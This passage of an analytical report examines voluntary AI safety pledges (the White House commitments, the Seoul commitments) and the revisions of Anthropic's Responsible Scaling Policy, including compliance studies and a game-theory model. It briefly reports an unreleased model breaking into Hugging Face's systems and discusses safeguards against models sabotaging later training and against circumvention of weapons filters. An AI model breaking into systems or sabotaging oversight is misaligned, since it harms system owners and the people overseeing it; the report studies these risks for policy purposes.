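7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Companies already had their own reasons to do several of these things. The signatories agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business", and most companies would guard their most valuable trade secret without a pledge. The signatories could meet the fourth commitment by adding AI to their existing reward programmes for software flaws. They also have to publish something about what a model can do anyway, because customers need to know before they buy access. The eighth commitment largely describes the companies' existing business. The companies went further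 when they agreed to external red-teaming and to sharing unflattering information with a government, because these bring them less commercial benefit.

The commitments about particular models applied only to future ones. In July 2023 they covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Signatories therefore did not have to change anything they were already selling, and the commitments did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. That was sensible, since some of the newcomers might never have built a model that the July wording covered.

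A narrow scope demands little of companies, but someone worried about new and poorly understood dangers might choose it too. The wording on duration is similarly ambiguous. Companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They may have expected a law and been preparing for it, or they may only have wanted to avoid obeying two sets of rules at once. They also didn't specify whose regulations would count, so a company could argue that a European or Californian law had released it from part of the pledge.

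The biggest gap concerned the decision to release a model. Ee and O'Brien point out that the companies promised to red-team their models without explaining how the results would affect that decision. A company could discover that its new model gave useful advice on making a weapon, publish a careful summary and release the model anyway without breaking a commitment. Unlike an if-then commitment, the pledge required a test without specifying a safeguard if the result was bad.

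The companies also left open when a developer should let anyone download a model's weights. Meta was doing this with some of its most advanced models and most of the other companies were reluctant to, so a rule either way would probably have led at least one company to refuse to sign. The companies promised to mark AI-generated sound and images but not text. Ee and O'Brien couldn't tell whether technical or political obstacles explained the omission.

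The pledge set modest rules, had many signatories and was announced while lawmakers were considering regulation. A company hoping to forestall regulation would want all three. But a White House in a hurry would also get them from seven rivals who all had to agree on the same wording, so the pledge's content doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What the signatories could show for their promises

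By the end of 2024, most signatories had had more than a year to act. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check of whether they did. Its four researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every answer separately and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

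The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 55% |
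| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

Weight protection has the lowest average score, which the researchers give as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results, either of which would put it last. Palantir's score alone would account for the difference, because the average is 17 percent if the company gets no marks for protecting weights and 22.9 percent if it gets full marks.

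These scores measure disclosure, which can differ widely from conduct. A company got a point only if it had published evidence, but only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, required it to publish anything. The best and worst scores are particularly poor guides to what companies did. Half of the signatories made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave them the maximum score for marking such content because they had none to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, which is still the highest average for any commitment. The low score for protecting weights may partly reflect good security, since describing defences in detail helps attackers.

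The scores show that in most cases outsiders could not tell whether a company had protected its weights. Some readers have taken them as a record of behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites the work as finding that companies "inconsistently fulfilled" earlier commitments and did worst on weight security, which is slightly more than the data can support.

The results are more informative for pledges that companies had little reason to fulfill in secret. A reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it, yet eight companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the American government's AI Safety Institute. Joining was easy for nearly any company, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had made the real concession of agreeing to give the institute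 access to their models for testing.

An overall score also combines very different promises. Anthropic got full marks for red-teaming and nothing for applying AI to society's greatest problems, but someone worried about catastrophes would hardly think the second result offsets part of the first. The researchers also found some commitments almost impossible to judge. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

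The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the pledge fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. The researchers' automated search also covered company actions from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. The researchers recommend that signatories of any future pledge report what they changed because of it. Nobody asked for such reports in 2023, when the administration said only that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

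### The Seoul pledge

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, companies went further than in the White House pledge by promising to decide in advance what they would do about a dangerous model. Nine of the 16 original signatories had also signed the White House pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. 01.AI and MiniMax from China and Magic and Nvidia from the United States joined later.

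In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; copy in AGORA), the signatories reaffirmed a list of "current best practices" that repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item. They also promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them and describe what it would do if it couldn't. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

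Unlike the White House pledge, the Seoul pledge was an if-then commitment with a serious obligation. It also had no competitor clause, so a signatory couldn't excuse itself by pointing to a reckless rival. But each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. A company that didn't want to stop could set its thresholds high. Signatories could also withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would harm the company out of proportion to the benefit to society. Their approaches "may evolve", as long as they published the changes and their reasons.

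The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes statements from thirteen of the sixteen companies. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak stressed how many companies from different parts of the world had agreed to the same commitments, which he said set a precedent for global standards. Leaving the thresholds to each company probably made it easier to get so many to agree.

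The companies emphasised different things. OpenAI mentioned the framework it had adopted the year before, so it was pledging something it had largely done already. It was also "particularly glad" that companies could refine their approaches as the science developed. Nick Clegg of Meta looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives", which suggests that Meta wanted fewer overlapping rules. IBM supported "effective regulation", and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said that the pledge helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, welcomed the attention to misinformation and data security, and wanted companies to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause problems. This suggests that he was more interested in other risks than in the catastrophic ones the pledge addressed.

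Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit, but the company has not published one.

### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what the twenty signatories have published:

| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
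| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, and several companies published theirs within days of the summit. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, which it revised ten days later. It issued another version in August. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully met the pledge.

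The number of companies with frameworks then stopped growing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve in May 2025. METR still counted twelve that December, and *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Zhu, reported the same number. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were inclined to comply. Those that missed it faced no further deadline and apparently no consequence serious enough to change their minds.

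None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observed. Signing seems to have made little difference to at least one of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine developers, gave Zhipu (now Z.ai) an overall score of 0.88 out of 4.3. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul pledge and has no framework either, scored 0.87.

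Mistral came last in the same index. Replying to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company argued that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. There is a real disagreement about who should be responsible for safety, but releasing open models doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, because Meta also released open models and published one. Mistral has since signed a European code that requires it to send a framework to regulators but not to publish it, so it may have one that the public can't read.

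A company that signed the Seoul pledge and then did nothing was in much the same position as a free rider in the chemical industry. A prime minister's press release listed it alongside the most careful companies, and its absence from METR's list nine months later attracted far less attention than the press release had.

### What the published frameworks promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies were doing much less than their competitors had shown to be possible.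 The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless in practice.

Some of the weakest areas are ones the companies had specifically promised to address in Seoul. They had agreed that outsiders should be able to tell what risk was intolerable, and that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies develop their own risk management than to holding them to account.

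By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share that concern, so its harsh grades are unsurprising, but the changes are a matter of record. They are hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, under which a company must not deploy a model whose risks it can't bring below its thresholds, whatever its rivals are doing. A company might answer that its approach has evolved, which the pledge allows if the company publicly explains why.

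To test how openly companies report such changes, Zhu traced individual commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and compared each change with the company's account of the revision. For 64 percent of 392 significant changes, someone who read only that account would have missed the change or its direction. In about half of those cases, the account at least mentioned the general subject. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

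Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. For example, Google DeepMind dropped a figure that defined how much an AI model would have to speed up research to count as dangerous, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and with these included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all changes. Companies more often failed to mention a commitment they had loosened than one they had tightened. Zhu warns against treating these omissions as concealment, since the people who write a summary may simply describe the changes they care about. He also relied on language models for much of the classification, and no second person checked his judgements independently.

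None of this shows whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* acknowledges that this often remains unclear. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had promised to have an outsider check their compliance.

### Preparing the way for law or taking its place

Ee and O'Brien wondered in 2023 whether the White House commitments would become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Many supporters of the two pledges wanted them to lead to regulation. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hoped in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* that the White House commitments would lead to binding and detailed ones. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, said the Seoul pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

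Some law did follow the pledges. Biden issued his executive order in October 2023, and the European Union's code of practice and a Californian law now both require large developers to have the kind of framework that companies promised in Seoul. This is good evidence that the Seoul pledge, or the company policies behind it, influenced what legislators asked for, but weaker evidence that the pledge made legislation more likely. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021 and would have regulated AI in some form without the Seoul summit.

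Other evidence suggests that pledges let governments put off legislating. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of them had not done so by late April 2024. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements, which were also voluntary, "speak for themselves".

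The companies later made different choices about the European code, which helps companies show that they comply with binding law. Meta signed both pledges but declined to sign the code. This is consistent with preferring promises to rules, although Meta could also have objected to particular provisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had the three highest scores on the White House commitments, all signed the code. If those three had hoped that a pledge would spare them from regulation, they adapted quickly when it didn't.

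In the United States, the change of administration removed most of what the White House commitments were supposed to lead to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* recounts that Donald Trump, after taking office in January 2025, revoked the orders that had established federal AI safety requirements. The legislation that Biden's officials had promised had not passed by then. Nobody cancelled the commitments, and companies had intended to keep them until regulation replaced them. Since no federal regulation had done so, they remained in force on paper.

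This doesn't mean that the pledge prevented a federal law. Congress fails to pass most bills, and an election ended Biden's executive order. Showing that it did would require evidence that legislators gave up because of the pledge, such as a sponsor who dropped a bill and cited the companies' promises. The more modest conclusion is that the pledges affected the content of AI law in places that were going to legislate anyway, and left a weak substitute for federal law in the United States, where Congress wasn't going to pass one.

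The pledges were weak partly because they depended on someone in government continuing to ask about them. A company that broke a White House commitment in 2025 would have been breaking a promise to an administration that had already left office. In September 2026 the Trump administration obtained new promises from six companies, which this time included an external auditor.

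## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a promise meant to be copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on its own on 19 September 2023, before companies promised in Seoul to write documents of this kind. It hoped others would copy the policy, and eleven companies eventually published something similar. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the best-known part, an implied promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind.

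### Safety levels and an implied pause

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it couldn't yet say what protections such capable models would need. A model had to move up a level when it reached a capability threshold. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need ASL-3 safeguards, which include tighter security around the model's weights and filters on dangerous questions and answers.

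Anthropic therefore had to keep testing its models as it trained more powerful ones, and to have the next level's safeguards ready in time. It promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing new ones, if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The promise appeared in bold on the policy's second page, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

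After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated its abilities. One set wasn't designed to show the policy's sixfold safety margin. None of these lapses sounds dangerous, and Anthropic didn't have to publish them. But version 2.0, released in October 2024, relaxed some of the rules that Anthropic had failed to meet, extending the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the numerical margin. In the announcement, reposted as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company still restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

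Anthropic narrowed another rule in May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get around the filters than to steal the model. Karnofsky thinks stopping skilled employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Still, when Anthropic had to meet the standard, it lowered it to something it could achieve.

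### The four effects Anthropic hoped for

Anthropic's first hope was that the policy would create discipline inside the company, and it says the policy did. Its researchers built filters accurate enough for ASL-3 at what it calls reasonable cost. Karnofsky is less sure that the policy helped security. It led staff to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, and he worries that less glamorous security work suffered.

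Anthropic also hoped for a race to the top and for wider agreement about risks. It expected that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade companies and governments to act. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish.

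The fourth hope was cooperation with governments. Anthropic never expected to stop the best state-backed attackers alone, and assumed that by the time it had to stop them, governments would see the danger and help. Anthropic says government policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth instead.

A private policy could have provided some of the internal discipline. The other three effects depend on outsiders reading the policy and acting on it, so Anthropic's stated aims explain why it published the policy. Those aims don't rule out other motives, such as attracting researchers who worry about AI.

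### How the policy spread

GovAI counts eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and says many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Anthropic claims to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which followed "within a few months". OpenAI had a framework by the end of 2023. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, when it must have known what governments were about to ask for.

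OpenAI and Anthropic may also have followed the same advice, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges drawing on METR's proposal for such policies. Two companies that accept the same proposal will publish similar documents even if neither cares what the other does.

The Seoul deadline explains most of the later frameworks better than imitation does. Apart from Anthropic, METR lists eleven companies that signed in Seoul and published a framework for severe risks, and these appear to be the same as GovAI's eleven. Most of them waited until 2025, the year of the deadline. If Anthropic's example had been enough, some would probably have published earlier, and at least one company that never signed would probably have published a framework too. The deadline wasn't enough either, since some signatories ignored it. The pledge probably influenced whether and when companies published,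 and Anthropic's policy probably influenced what they wrote.

A better sign of a race to the top is that some other companies have built filters like Anthropic's that block advice on biological weapons. The Seoul pledge didn't include that safeguard, and building it costs more than writing a document. These companies may have reached the same conclusion about the danger independently, but they at least had an example showing that such filters could work in a commercial product.

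### What happens if a rival is careless

In its 2023 proposal, METR addressed the risk that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a company could continue if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had no other way left to prevent the danger. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

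Anthropic's first competitor clause was narrower than the one in version 2.0. According to GovAI, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The version 2.0 clause covered situations much closer to ordinary competition. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

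OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. The company doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

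OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's. It applies only after a rival has released its system, while Anthropic could act when a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI also set a minimum for its own safeguards, which Anthropic's clause did not. But OpenAI's summary of its clause includes no promise like Anthropic's to campaign for regulation. Each company would decide for itself whether its conditions had been met. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's wording at the time. Anthropic's clause was by then six months old and sat in a footnote.

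Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026 with an appendix that lists when competitors' behaviour obliges it to be stricter. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation in May, when it published a separate document about legal compliance. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had just determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

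Both companies thus began rewriting their rules as their models neared the levels at which those rules would be most burdensome. A sceptic would predict this of promises that required little of companies when they made them, but it would also happen if companies tried in good faith to write rules for future models and guessed badly.

### The game between two companies

A simple game shows when one company's policy could lead another to match it. Suppose that two companies must each decide whether to adopt a costly safety rule. If both adopt it, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 2, because their products are more dangerous. If only one adopts it, that company falls behind and gets 0, while its rival gets 4. Adopting also brings a reward, r, from outside the race. One company's results are then:

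| | Rival adopts | Rival doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | 3 + r | r |
| Company doesn't adopt | 4 | 2 |

If the rival adopts, the company does better by adopting only when 3 + r is more than 4, so r must exceed 1. If the rival doesn't, r must exceed 2. There are therefore three possibilities:

- with r below 1, neither company adopts, although both would prefer the result in which both do;
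- with r between 1 and 2, each adopts only if the other does;
- with r above 2, both adopt whatever the other does.

A company often has to choose before it knows what its rival will do. If it estimates the chance that the rival will adopt as p, it should adopt when p is greater than 2 − r. That threshold is 50 percent when r is 1.5 and 20 percent when r is 1.8.

Setting an example works when r is between 1 and 2. If r is 1.5 and one company visibly adopts first, its rival gets 4.5 for copying and 4 for refusing, so it copies, and both are better off than if neither had adopted. If r is 0.5, the rival gets 3.5 for copying and 4 for refusing, so it refuses, and the first company is left with 0.5. If r is above 2, both companies would have adopted without an example.

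A competitor clause changes the result when r is low. Suppose that r is 0.5 and the first company promises to keep the rule only while its rival does. If the rival refuses, it can get 4 only briefly, because the first company will drop the rule too and both will get 2. Copying the rule, which gets the rival 3.5, is now the better choice. A clause that looks like a loophole can therefore put pressure on a rival, but only if the rival knows about it, believes it and can't gain a decisive lead before the first company reacts. Anthropic's clause was poorly suited to this, because it was in a footnote and employees were telling people that the policy bound the company.

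Job candidates are one source of pressure on AI companies to copy each other's responsible practices. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect from customers and the media at times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would give rival companies an exaggerated idea of its importance.

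Customers can push r either way. A corporate buyer may want a written safety policy, while a biologist whose harmless question runs into a filter may switch to a competitor. Law can raise r the most, because a company that ignores it can face penalties whatever its rivals do. California, New York and the European Union have started to require the largest developers to write safety frameworks, so r for having a framework is probably now above 2 for these companies. But Karnofsky says no law has come close to requiring a pause or specific ambitious safeguards. This would explain why companies copied the document and some of the filters but have since been backing away from promises to pause.

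Karnofsky rejects the game's assumption that each company would prefer that everyone be careful. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that too many companies don't want to slow down at all, and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal because it would give them a better chance of winning. Such a company's payoff might be only 1 if both adopt the rule. It would then need r above 3 to copy an adopter, but only above 2 to adopt alone, so Anthropic's example would make it less willing to adopt. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic argued similarly in June 2026 that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to another.

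Karnofsky's alternative is to find safeguards cheap enough that companies will adopt them without agreeing about the danger. His model is a campaign funded by his former employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, in which a few protesters would ask a grocer or fast-food chain to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. The company would often agree quickly to avoid bad publicity. He estimates that companies have kept about half of these pledges, perhaps more. In the game, a cheaper rule narrows the gap that r has to close. But this approach works only for cheap rules, and a pause is about the most expensive one a frontier developer could adopt.

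### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case that others should act; the political climate had turned against regulation; and it might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models on its own. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but said this would betray the policy's intent. It restructured the policy instead, before its models reached those levels.

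Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the most careless developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

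| When models can… | Anthropic alone plans to… | It recommends that every developer… |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | maintain at least its ASL-3 safeguards | make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | withstand well-funded attackers, probably including many states |
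| sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | make a strong argument that the models won't do so |
| automate or greatly speed up AI research | pursue security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test its models and filters | protect against leading states and against its own employees, including the chief executive |

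The gap between the last two columns is small for the first danger and widest for the last. Anthropic's promises are firmest for the dangers it already knows how to handle. It says it expects to meet its own recommendation on known weapons, but that it can't guarantee the safety of AI capable of automating research.

GovAI points out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. The new policy changes the starting point for future safeguards and drops the implied promise to pause. Under the old policy, the company would begin with strict safeguards and might relax them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind.

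Anthropic also removed a threshold at a convenient time. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. The change saved Anthropic little immediate work, because it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it removed a duty that the company would probably soon have faced for every new model.

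Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals, many with target dates. Anthropic grades itself on these goals and describes them as "not hard commitments". Karnofsky argues that such goals discipline a company best when they are ambitious but achievable. He found that the old policy's goals for ASL-4 were so daunting that staff either contemplated desperate gambles or made small improvements and hoped they would never have to comply.

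Some goals were easy to meet. Anthropic had promised to launch ambitious security research projects, and in April it reported that it had. A harder goal was to become at least as good, by January 2027, at finding ways around its weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company achieved this in October 2026 with an automated system. Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so the goal wasn't trivial, although the company itself judged whether it had met it.

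The Risk Reports come out every three to six months and assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because competitors have similar ones, the report must compare the companies' safeguards and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must then both approve it. An outside review is required only if Anthropic decides that a report covers a model that can greatly speed up research and that the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

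Finally, an appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a model that can greatly speed up research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to show that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show the same, it will delay until it matches them.
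- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment covers a company with no close rival, which has room to be cautious. The second is the strategy of a company in the middle range of the game, which adopts a rule if its rivals do. Neither applies to a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it expects. One careless competitor can therefore release Anthropic from its obligation to delay, however many others are careful.

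### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again in April, twice, and in May and July. The Anthropic website still listed version 3.4, from July, as current when the company updated the page on 2 December 2026. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main changes were:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
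| 3.1 | 2 April | clarifies the threshold for automated research and states that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | redefines the threshold for automated research again and limits who must see full Risk Reports |

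Version 3.2 strengthened outside checks by no longer letting the company's managers choose the reviewers alone, but version 3.4 weakened an internal check. Anthropic had said that sharing full reports with many employees would let them object if the public version left out too much. It now has to show the full text to at least 200 people instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, and everyone else with that clearance gets a version with minimal omissions. Anthropic's stated reason is that a growing company must protect sensitive information.

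The threshold for automated research matters most, because it determines which models the first two commitments in the appendix apply to. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic specified in July that steady progress wouldn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of rapid self-improvement. By May, according to The Next Web, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its own systems, but that alone wouldn't meet either test.

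### Was a promise broken?

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had spent about a year pushing for it, denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal of such policies. He judges a policy by how much risk it removes for a given amount of "business pain", and fears that burdensome rules with small benefits will turn people against safety work. He had also expected a new kind of policy to change drastically.

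Not all early supporters played down the pause. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by someone helping refine the idea, argued that Anthropic's policy reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if safeguards weren't ready. The post also warned that voluntary policies couldn't replace regulation.

GovAI's analysts were negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They saw three options for a company that couldn't meet its requirements: pause and fall behind, use the competitor clause and be tempted to understate the danger of its models, or openly drop the promise. They preferred the last. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also argue that if competition is the underlying problem, Anthropic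 should press harder for regulation.

GovAI feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse. Anthropic's example can't explain all the retreats from pausing that the Future of Life Institute recorded at other companies, because OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before version 3.0. But if companies copy one another's safeguards, they may well copy retreats too.

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He argues that the company benefited from looking more committed than it was, and should now lose some trust. But he gives it credit for announcing the change in advance, and he doesn't want it to follow a bad rule just because it wrote the rule down. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and reported the talk about a mast, takes a similar view. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it,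 but that the company should answer for having made the promise.

Both cite an online exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger called this an "exceedingly lazy" reading and quoted the relevant sentence in bold. He now says he was only defending the clarity of the conditions, and never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't change them. Habryka answers in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the condition that mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, since they could rewrite the policy if they didn't.

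Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy had an escape clause, in a footnote, from the start. This answers the simplest accusation, because the footnote showed that Anthropic had not promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

The clause is a weaker defence of what Anthropic did in 2026, because the company didn't use it. The 2023 wording required an extreme emergency, and the 2024 wording required a rival that was endangering the world. Version 3.0 says that the feared situation hadn't arisen. Anthropic relied instead on its much broader right to revise the policy. A reader who knew about the clause could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would keep its promise until a rival did something dangerous.

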